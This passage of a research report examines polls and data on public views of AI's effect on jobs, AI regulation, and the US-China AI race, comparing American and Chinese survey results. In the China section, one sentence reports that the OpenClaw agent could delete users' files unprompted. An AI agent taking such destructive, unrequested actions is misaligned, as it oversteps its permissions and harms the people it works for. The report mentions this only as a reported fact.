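Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is low by historical standards, and a wave of AI layoffs large enough to justify the public's expectations would normally have pushed it up. But the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon points out in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) that the workforce was shrinking in the summer, when unemployment was 4.1%.

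Goldman Sachs has tried to count AI layoffs directly. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has usually recorded 1.5 million to 2 million layoffs and discharges a month in recent years, so AI was the stated cause of roughly 0.3% of them. The recent pace of AI layoffs is probably faster than the average, but even five times the average would be about 1.5% of all layoffs and discharges.

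That small share is compatible with headlines about AI being a leading reason for job cuts, because those headlines are based on cuts that companies announce and explain. Most layoffs are at restaurants, building firms, warehouses and other employers that announce nothing.

Companies have reasons to overstate AI's role in layoffs. A firm that overhired or has falling sales looks better to investors if it says AI has made the staff unnecessary. Other firms cut jobs because of what they hope AI will do. TechSpot reports that Meta cut 10% of its workforce, then abandoned plans for a second round amid disappointing results from AI and resistance from employees. It also reports that some employers are rehiring people they had replaced.

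The count also misses a lot. If a bank stops advertising for junior analysts, or doesn't replace the ones who leave, there is no layoff to count. Freelancers who lose clients are not laid off either. Since most people dislike the idea of AI replacing workers, some companies will prefer to describe layoffs caused by AI as restructuring.

Asking workers avoids relying on what companies say. Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed adults in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had earned a promotion they connected with AI. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 3% would be nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count.

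Both numbers are rough. Dixon's sample left out people who were unemployed at the time, including anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another, which would make 3% too low. But workers often cannot know why they lost a job. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, and even a few careless respondents who click "yes" to everything could produce much of a 3% result. The true number of people who have lost jobs to AI probably lies between the two estimates. Dixon, who describes himself as an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few workers reported losses, and notes that other researchers in the United States and abroad have not found widespread effects on the labor market.

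### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that people have lost work to AI concerns those at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment in them by age. Software development and customer service ranked near the top. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

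Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) cites reporting that instead blames the decline on remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced staff. The Stanford economists found that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. They could not run an experiment, though, and the fall began around the time technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring. AI probably caused some of the decline, but how much is uncertain. The data stop in 2025, and models have become much better at office work since then.

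A decline like this would barely show in the national figures, because workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and an employer that hires fewer beginners has no AI layoffs to report. The decline would also fit what workers told CNBC about entry-level jobs. People looking for their first job may be right to worry, even though most current workers are right that AI has not taken theirs.

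Four years of mild effects do not refute the public's forecast, which covers 10 or 20 years, but polls cannot show that the forecast is right. In a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, cited by TechSpot, 99% of executives expected AI to lead to job cuts within two years. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports a sharp increase in the share of adults who are very concerned that people who want work cannot find it. The survey question did not mention AI, so weak hiring of any kind could explain the increase.

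### Does fear of job loss explain support for regulation?

Support for regulating AI seems to depend more on worry about society than on personal risk. In Quinnipiac's table, women were 16 points more likely than men to fear for their own jobs but only 3 points more likely to say the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Democratic and Republican workers were about equally afraid for their jobs, yet the parties differed by 29 points on regulation. Support for regulation follows expectations for jobs in general more closely than fear for one's own job, at least across parties and levels of education.

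Comparing groups in this way can mislead, because it doesn't show which individuals hold both views. But evidence on individuals is consistent with the group comparison. In March, CBS News (2026) found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict it. Annenberg's respondents also differed sharply on regulation depending on the effect they expected AI to have on the country.

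These are correlations, and a general distrust of AI companies could explain both the pessimistic forecasts and the support for regulation. In the May CBS poll, large majorities thought companies were encouraging people to use AI to gain power and replace human workers. Someone who believes that has reason to want regulation even if no jobs have been lost yet.

In an experiment reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave American workers information about the present and future effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. The study came before ChatGPT and did not cover AI regulation, so it is weak evidence about opinion in 2026. But it suggests that alarming people about jobs will not automatically win their support for a given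 policy.

If people worry mostly about society rather than their own jobs, regulation can gain support before any mass layoffs, including from people whose own jobs are safe. That support may also matter less in elections, because a voter who expects other people to lose work has less at stake than one who has lost it.

### What people want done

Protecting workers is one of the most popular aims for AI policy in both parties, and about eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's September poll called it highly important. *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) reports that 81% of voters said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Because the question combined regulation and job protection, it doesn't show how many voters would be satisfied with a plan for only one.

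In the March CBS poll, more respondents wanted government policy to restrict AI than to promote it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Majorities told Pew they opposed letting AI make final decisions on hiring or firing, and 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they would not take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor.

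"Protecting workers" could mean retraining, longer unemployment benefits, a tax on automation or a ban on some layoffs. These policies have very different costs, and AP-NORC did not ask people to choose between them, so its poll gives legislators little guidance in drafting worker-protection bills. In the CNBC survey, four in ten students had considered changing their field of study because of AI, and a quarter of workers had considered changing industries.

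## What do people in China think about AI, jobs and regulation?

Most survey respondents in China expect AI to do more good than harm, and about half think they could lose their jobs to it. They favor regulation about as strongly as Americans do, but most think the existing rules are good enough.

### The optimistic results

The best-known figure is that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see more benefit than harm in AI. It comes from data the polling company Ipsos collected in spring 2025, though writers usually credit Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which used the Ipsos data. Ipsos (2026) has since repeated the survey in 32 countries, with about 1,000 respondents each in mainland China and the United States. In China, 85% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States. Because the question was about products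 and services, someone who likes a translation app could agree and still worry about what AI will do to society.

A University of Melbourne study, partly funded by the accounting firm KPMG, also measured attitudes to AI in China. KPMG's summary of the Chinese results, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), reports that 68% of respondents were willing to trust AI and only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Some articles cite a figure of 73% from the same study, but that is for trust in AI at work.

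In September 2026 the state news agency Xinhua reported that 69% of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Its article, *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), credits only "a recent survey", but the figure is almost certainly KPMG's. New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes a New York Times article from March that gives 69% for China and 35% for the United States, and cites KPMG's survey of 47 countries. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, the last month of the survey's fieldwork. According to IT Brief Australia, the fieldwork began in November 2024 and ended that January, so the results were about 20 months old when Xinhua reported them.

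### The anxious results

In August 2026, Tencent, which makes the messaging app WeChat, published a report on AI and work with a research center at Fudan University in Shanghai. China News Service's *AI会不会抢走工作？* (2026) reports that 62.0% of respondents worried that someone who knew AI better would replace them, while 54.3% worried that AI would take their job. The article gives no sample size or method, so the 7.7-point gap could be noise. Tencent also sells AI products and benefits if people believe they must learn to use them. The 62.0% figure may partly reflect the popularity of a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that people will lose their jobs to someone who uses AI. Semafor reports that the remark has been trending on WeChat.

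In S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), 47% of adult internet users in China and 45% in the United States agreed that they were afraid of losing their job to AI someday. S&P published the results in June 2026 but surveyed 2,500 Americans in March 2025 and 1,000 people in China in June 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

A newer Ipsos survey found a much larger difference. In spring 2026, 52% of Chinese workers thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, twice the American share. The results may differ because the earlier survey measured fear and Ipsos measured expectation. Americans may fear losing a job to AI someday without thinking it likely by 2031, while Chinese workers may think it likely without being very afraid.

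| Ipsos question | China, 2025 | China, 2026 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 83% | 85% | 38% |
| AI products make me excited | 80% | 83% | 33% |
| AI products make me nervous | 34% | 40% | 64% |
| AI is likely to replace my job within five years | 43% | 52% | 25% |
| AI will make my job better | 62% | 71% | 30% |
| AI will make the job market better | 44% | 55% | 18% |

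With 1,000 respondents a year, a change of more than about 5 points is unlikely to be sampling error. Chinese workers therefore became more likely to expect to be replaced over the year, but Chinese respondents also became more hopeful about their jobs.

By contrast, a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people found that concern about job displacement fell from 60.5% to 39.44% in 2025, according to *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026), which doesn't name the survey. More people (45.79%) worried that relying on AI would weaken their own abilities. Worry about jobs could have fallen during 2025 and risen again in early 2026, but differences in question wording are a more likely explanation for the conflicting results. The trend in China will remain much less certain than the rise in American workers' fears until someone publishes answers to the same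 question over several years.

### How both can be true

Many people in China are both excited and nervous about AI. In an Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents there said AI products made them excited and 40% said they made them nervous, so at least 23% said both. In the United States, 33% said excited and 64% said nervous, so it's possible that no one said both.

Half of Chinese workers expected AI to replace their current job, yet only 6% of respondents thought it would make their job worse. Most of those who expected to be replaced must therefore have thought that AI would improve their job or leave it as it was. Perhaps they expected AI to take over the dull parts, or assumed that they would move to something better. Similarly, Tencent and Fudan found that skilled AI users scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on an index of anxiety, but 20.3 points higher on confidence that they could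 adapt.

Some of the overlap probably comes from a habit of agreeing with survey statements. In the Ipsos survey, 79% of Chinese respondents said they didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway, and 52% said they trusted AI tools and so didn't check their work. At least 31% therefore agreed with both statements, which are hard to reconcile. This habit would inflate both the optimistic and the fearful answers, so the true share who expect AI to replace them may be below 52%. It would not explain the hopeful answers about jobs, because that question asked people to choose between better, worse and the same.

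### Why are people in China so optimistic?

One explanation for positive views of AI in China is that people there have benefited from technology. Semafor mentions smartphones, high-speed trains and drone deliveries, which all arrived within a generation. In the Ipsos survey, 85% of respondents in China said AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past few years, compared with 36% in the United States. Among workers, 90% in China and 49% in the United States said AI tools had saved them time in the past year. People in other Asian countries where living standards have risen quickly are nearly as positive. In India, 80% saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, as did 77% in Indonesia and 74% in Thailand.

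Those countries also suggest that propaganda doesn't fully explain Chinese optimism, because their governments and media are very different from China's. State promotion probably still contributes. Chan, the Brookings specialist, summarizes the official message for Semafor as "AI is great, let's go all in." Xinhua attributes the optimism to practical benefits, legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change, and doesn't mention jobs.

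Censors still allow some worry about AI, and they seem to accept it when the proposed remedy is for workers to study harder. The phrase "AI anxiety" has trended on WeChat, and the state-run China News Service reported the Tencent and Fudan results. Its article ends with Hu Anning, a dean at Fudan, saying that AI is changing the structure of employment more than the number of jobs, and that the real question is whether workers can keep up.

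Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, argues that outsiders often mistake the fear of being left behind for enthusiasm for AI. Qian traces this fear to the 1990s, when market competition was ruining many of China's state enterprises. In 1997 the government decided to consolidate the strategic ones and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse, under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. Tiexi, an industrial district of the northeastern city of Shenyang, had once made all of the country's lathes and tower cranes. By the late 1990s, 80% of the companies that made them had stopped production, and half of the district's 300,000 industrial workers were out of work.

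In the south, by contrast, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001, and factories with Hong Kong owners employed about six million people there. In Qian's account, people learned from upheavals like this that change was inevitable and that adapting was the only permissible response. People who learned this will hurry to adopt AI whether or not they like it.

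Young people have a more immediate reason to fear falling behind. Qian puts youth unemployment at close to 17%. The official rate covers people aged 16 to 24, excluding students. China's statistics bureau began excluding students after it stopped publishing the old series in 2023, when the rate had passed 21%.

The rush to install OpenClaw in China earlier in 2026 may have reflected fear about jobs more than enthusiasm for AI. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can organize email and book travel on its user's computer. Programmers across China earned money by going door to door to install it, and technology companies profited from selling users the AI usage it needed. Many observers saw a public eager for the next technology, but Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told Semafor it was closer to "grassroots career panic". Installation figures can't settle the question because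 they don't show why people installed the agent. The rush faded after users discovered that it could delete their files unprompted.

Some survey results fit Qian's account. In S&P Global's data, the oldest Chinese respondents were the most fearful, with 55% of those aged 55 or over afraid that AI could eliminate their job, compared with 35% of Americans of that age. In the United States, people aged 18 to 24 were the most fearful. A Chinese respondent aged 55 was in their late twenties when the layoffs peaked, old enough to have lost a job or watched colleagues lose theirs. But S&P surveyed only 1,000 people in China, so its oldest group was small, and some of them had probably retired.

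Fear of being left behind cannot be the whole explanation either, because India and Indonesia are nearly as optimistic and did not go through China's layoffs. A survey comparing the northeast with the Pearl River Delta would test Qian's argument better than any national average. The reason for the optimism matters politically, because people who like AI because it has improved their lives may put up with some job losses. Those who adopt it out of fear could turn against it if it takes their work anyway, as some taxi drivers in Wuhan did when robotaxis arrived.

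### What people want from regulation

The most detailed comparison is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, July 2026), which reports a survey of 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited them from online panels in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education.

Respondents first said how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. They then took part in a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in three ways:

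- the purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules
- the rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

A computer assigned the features at random, so the effect of each feature is the difference in how often people chose proposals with and without it. In the United States, respondents picked about 58% of the proposals aimed at safety and 42% of those aimed at innovation, a gap of 16.8 points. Making people choose between proposals also keeps a habit of agreeing from affecting the results. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to rate each proposal separately, Chinese respondents gave higher ratings regardless of a proposal's features.

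The table gives average support for regulation and then the gaps in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks a gap that sampling error could explain.

| Country | Support for regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
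| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |

Support for regulation was highest in China, but it was only slightly higher than in the United States, and the difference seems to depend on who answered. After Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for age, education, income and a range of attitudes, support in the two countries was almost identical.

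The two publics want different things from regulation, however. Americans care most about its purpose, and prefer safety to innovation by a wide margin. Chinese respondents had little preference between the two, but strongly preferred the government to technology firms. They also preferred national rules to international ones, especially for warfare, while Americans had no clear preference. Neither public is calling for international rules on AI, unlike people in the other five countries.

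Chinese policy is close to what Chinese respondents chose. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that a national, government-written rule aimed at innovation would win about 57% of the time in China, one point less than the most popular combination. The current American approach most resembles national self-regulation by firms aimed at innovation, which would win about 40% of the time among Americans, the lowest of the eight combinations. Beijing may be following public opinion, or years of official messages may have shaped that opinion, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which.

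KPMG's results suggest that support for AI regulation in China is largely support for existing rules. In China, 63% said AI regulation was needed and 69% said current safeguards were sufficient. Across all 47 countries, 70% said regulation was needed but only 43% thought current laws were adequate, according to the full report (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025). Most Americans say their government has done too little, whereas a Chinese official could read the same level of support for regulation as approval of current policy.

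### Do people in threatened jobs want more regulation?

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant differences in support for regulation between managers and professionals, skilled office workers, manual workers and people outside the labor force. They suggest that worry about displacement is spread widely across occupations. Fear for one's own job may instead have little to do with support for regulation, as the American polls also suggest.

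The occupational groups are too broad to rule out an effect of occupation. A translator and a surgeon are both professionals, but AI threatens their work to very different degrees. The result also combines all seven countries, so it doesn't show that occupation is irrelevant in China. The question was about regulation in general rather than protection for workers.

Social position affected what kind of rules people preferred. Lundgren and Tallberg compared an elite group, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. In both respects the elite group was closer to the Chinese pattern.

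### Earlier polls, including one on a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The following month, Zeng Yi and colleagues at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing surveyed 566 people in China about the proposal. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* reports that about 27% supported the pause and about 6% wanted to pause all AI research. More than 90% wanted a framework for ethics, safety and governance to cover every large model used in public services. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between support for rules and support for a pause is too large to dismiss.

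A year later, researchers surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which train many of China's future officials and engineers. China Brief's *Survey* reports that 80% thought AI would do more good than harm for society, while 7.5% thought it could do more harm. The longer version of *Survey* compares this with a 2022 Ipsos poll, in which 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks. Chinese optimism about AI therefore predates ChatGPT and has lasted through several years of high youth unemployment.

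### Who answers, and what pollsters can ask

The international surveys all question people online. Ipsos describes its American sample as representative of adults under 75, but warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated or affluent than the population. It also finds that, across countries, people with higher incomes are the most positive about AI and the least nervous, so its Chinese figures probably overstate how positive people in China are about AI. Differences in age and education can't explain the whole gap between countries, though. Stanford HAI notes that the country differences in the Melbourne study remained after the researchers controlled for both.

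Weighting only partly solves the problem, as Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese sample shows. Only 14.6% of its members had no more than a lower secondary education, and no respondent counted for more than 2.05 people. Even if everyone in that group had the maximum weight, they would make up only 30% of the weighted sample, compared with about 60% of the population in China's 2020 census. Factory workers and delivery drivers who left school at 15 are a large part of the workforce, and the survey gives them far too little influence.

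Pollsters also face legal limits. Under rules that China's statistics bureau issued in 2004, foreign organizations must hire a licensed Chinese firm to survey the public, and social surveys need official approval. Researchers therefore have good reason to leave out questions that might prevent approval. Ipsos has no Chinese results for two of its questions, on using AI to make realistic political advertisements and on using it for national defense. It gives no reason, but both subjects are sensitive.

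The limits on polling don't seem to cover every political subject. KPMG reports that 58% of respondents in China were concerned about AI-generated content or bots manipulating elections, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked Chinese respondents about AI in policing and their confidence in the government. Pollsters can evidently ask what people think of AI, though it is harder to ask whether the party is right to promote it.

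### Measuring what people won't say

Even when pollsters are allowed to ask a question, people may give a safe answer instead of their real view, as they may in public. This is called preference falsification. A list experiment estimates how common it is without requiring anyone to reveal their opinion.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people think the government is too eager to replace workers with AI. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot this week" and "I prefer paper books". The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true for them, so nobody can tell from an answer of "three" which ones a person had in mind.

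If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.3, the extra statement added 0.4 to the average, so about 40% of people agree with it. If only 15% agree when asked directly, about 25% are hiding their view.

The method is imprecise because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If answers in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, two groups of 500 give a margin of error of 12 percentage points. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 17,000 interviews. The method can also fail if the sensitive statement changes how people answer the others, or if frightened respondents give a low number to be safe. If all five statements are true for someone, they have to reveal the sensitive opinion or lie.

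Published list experiments have found that many people in China conceal their political views. *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) tested four common measures of support for the government in an online survey. Support was about 25 percentage points lower on each measure when people answered through lists than when they were asked directly. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90% supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but 50% to 70% did in list experiments. Carter, Carter and Schick treat even those figures as upper limits, since some people may not trust the list either.

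Neither study covered AI, and admitting to being nervous about a chatbot is much safer than admitting to opposing the party. But subtracting 25 points from the AI results is a useful test of how much concealment could change them. The share who see more benefits than drawbacks would fall from 85% to 60%, still far above the American 38%. The share who call current safeguards sufficient would fall from 69% to 44%, about the same as the worldwide figure. Concealment is also most likely on the safeguards question, because people answering it are judging their government's work. The optimism about AI is probably real, but satisfaction with how the government regulates it could be much weaker than it looks.

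## Would Americans accept slower AI if it helped China catch up?

A majority of Americans would probably accept slower AI even if it helped China catch up, but a smaller majority than the best-known polls suggest. About eight in ten choose safety rules over speed when the only stated drawback is slower AI. In one poll, a majority of voters also preferred stricter rules when warned that China might take the lead. But more people choose speed when pollsters mention China, and many hope to slow China down too.

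### Slowing down is more popular than stopping

Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of adults in AP-NORC's September poll said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Labow reports that majorities of both parties said it was too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding that view.

In a Fox News poll from early 2026, registered voters gave almost the same answers about the *use* of AI. Six in ten said it was moving too quickly, three in ten said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow. The similarity suggests that most people don't distinguish between developing frontier AI and adopting AI more widely.

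People can think AI is developing too fast without supporting any particular remedy. In September, respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll were given four options for what US AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down, which fits the CBS News poll from the same month. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion.

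Support for stopping is much higher when a poll offers no milder option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. This condition is stricter than Quinnipiac's, because proving a system safe is much harder than evaluating it. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute likewise preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, but not to mandatory standards. In these three surveys, about two-thirds preferred a pause to doing nothing, but less than a third preferred it to a milder alternative.

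The type of AI seems to matter too. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a compilation by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors strict regulation, reports that 40% of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey wanted work on "expert-level AI" halted until it is proven controllable and safe. Another 17% thought nobody should ever develop it. People may see "expert-level" AI as more of a threat to their jobs than the "powerful" AI in Quinnipiac's poll.

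Many people who want AI to slow down still expect to use it. Public Citizen also cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it.

### How much do Americans care about leading?

In June 2026, 43% of American adults told Pew that it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 members of Pew's probability panel.

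AP-NORC got a similar result three months later. Slightly under half of respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control and of protecting workers. Competing with China ranked last of the six goals that Ortutay and Sanders describe, just behind promoting innovation. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, which has a stake in the result because it represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens.

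*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the research institute RAND, seems to contradict these polls. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, where 10 meant critical to the national interest. The majority in the title is the 72% who answered 6 or more.

| Score for US leadership | Share of respondents |
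|---|---|
| 10 | 37% |
| 9 | 7% |
| 8 | 12% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 0 to 4 | 15% |

Someone who gave RAND a 6 might well have told Pew "somewhat important". If only scores of 9 and 10 count, RAND's share is about 44%, almost the same as Pew's 43%. Scores don't convert exactly to phrases, but most of the gap between 72% and 43% probably comes from where each organization set its cutoff. RAND also asked about leading in the "development and use" of AI, while Pew asked only about development. Americans may have become less interested in leading between the two surveys, but the scales are too different to tell.

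A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology, is easier to compare with Pew's. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, while in Pew's survey 77% said leadership was at least somewhat important. A politician could truthfully say either that more than three-quarters of Americans want to lead in AI or that fewer than half feel strongly about it.

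Views differ most by age. Only 26% of adults under 30 told Pew that leading in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those 65 and older. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to say so (54% to 34%), and men more likely than women (50% to 36%).

RAND found that people who knew more about AI applications placed more importance on American leadership, even after controlling for sex, education and age. They were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans want their country to lead because they see promise in the technology, and that concern about China comes from broader views of China. If that is right, Americans could come to care more about leading as they become more familiar with AI, whatever China does.

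### Many Americans think China is already ahead

More Americans think China is ahead in developing AI than think the United States is. Pew Research Center found that 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% the United States and 18% neither, while 33% were not sure. The United States is in fact ahead at the frontier, because American companies have better models and far more computing power. But some respondents may have been thinking of robots or electric cars, where Chinese companies are strong.

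Only about one American in eight is confident that the United States is ahead of China in AI, which complicates any question about giving up America's lead. People who think China is already ahead might see little to lose from stricter rules, or they might want to hurry and catch up.

Differences between groups suggest that Americans who think China is ahead are not in a hurry to speed up AI. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead (43% to 30%), yet they care less about the US leading and are more likely to say AI is developing too fast. Women are also more likely than men to think China is ahead (41% to 31%) and less likely to put great importance on the US leading. These comparisons don't show what individuals who think China is ahead would choose, and party loyalty could explain much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans.

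### What people choose when safety has a cost

In a 2025 survey, Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and speed. Vigers and Lall report that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant reducing the rules. The other 11% were unsure. Support for rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

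The question's wording made the rules more appealing in two ways. It described them as something to *maintain*, so respondents who dislike change could choose them too, and it included data security, which is popular with people who have no opinion about advanced AI. Slower development was the only downside mentioned in this question and in Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards, so neither result shows that people would accept China catching up.

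A December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters mentioned China. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach that would manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Each option included its benefit but not its downside. Voters could choose the careful approach while assuming that the United States would stay ahead anyway, so this poll probably also overstates how many would accept a Chinese lead.

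The AI Policy Institute had asked a similar question in 2024. In both parties, 75% preferred "a careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME presented this result as a rejection of the argument that the United States should race ahead without regulation to compete with China. But according to Public Citizen, the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter could have chosen it out of worry about China.

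Change Research, a polling company that works mostly for progressive clients, ran the most direct test, an April survey of 2,702 registered voters (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*). A majority preferred stricter rules even if those rules might give China the lead in AI. Swartz's summary gives no percentages, so the majority could be narrow.

In March 2025, Change Research asked a milder version of the question, in which stricter rules would make American companies less competitive globally. Majorities in every party chose the stricter rules. For 2026, Swartz reports only that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, including when the question mentioned China. Mentioning China may have reduced Republican support for the rules.

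### How much does a warning about China change people's minds?

The largest measured shift was in the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project. After a warning about China, support for the fastest possible development rose from 19% to 33%, and support for limits fell from 66% to 50%.

That poll probably exaggerates the effect. The same people answered the same question again after hearing an argument for only one side, and some may have guessed that the pollster expected them to change their answer. In a real debate, they would also hear from supporters of limits. The effect may not last either, since people answered soon after thinking about the threat.

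The table compares the polls by how they presented the cost of caution or the case for speed.

| Poll | Cost of caution, or case for speed | Rules or caution | Speed, or against the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | AI develops more slowly | 86% | 9% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Speed keeps the US ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
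| Swartz, April 2026 | China may take the lead | a majority | not given |
| America's New Majority Project, 2024 | China may become the world leader | 50% | 33% |

Support for speed is lowest in the polls that don't mention China and highest in the one that asked people to think about the threat from China. The samples, dates and questions also differ, so China can't explain the whole difference. As a rough test, we can apply the 16-point drop in support for rules that a warning about China produced in 2024. Gallup's 80% would fall to 64%, which is consistent with the majority that Swartz reports.

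Mentioning China may also change which age group is more cautious. In the December Fox poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and older to prefer the careful approach. In the early 2026 Fox poll, which asked only about pace, the older group was more likely to say AI was moving too fast. Older voters may dislike the speed of AI but worry more about losing to China, which would fit Pew's results on leadership. AP-NORC's poll doesn't fit this pattern. It also asked about pace without mentioning China, but people under 30 were more concerned than those 60 and older.

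A survey experiment would measure the effect of a warning much better. A pollster would randomly assign half the sample to read that slower development might let China take the lead, and the other half would answer the question without the warning. With 500 people in each half and the same design effect as AP-NORC's September poll, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8.5 points, small enough to detect a shift as large as the one in 2024. A third group could read both the warning and a reply from supporters of regulation, to show how much of the effect remains.

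None of the 2025 and 2026 polls discussed here included such an experiment. An older one, from before ChatGPT, appears in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, by GovAI, a research center on AI governance. All respondents read that analysts believed the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race, with billions of dollars going into autonomous weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random, including one with a nationalist argument. GovAI concluded that warning people about the dangers of an arms race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. Because the comparison group had also read about the arms race, the experiment could test the effect of the articles' arguments but not the effect of mentioning China at all. It also focused on military and security uses, where people may be less willing to fall behind than they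 are with office software.

### Slowing China down as well

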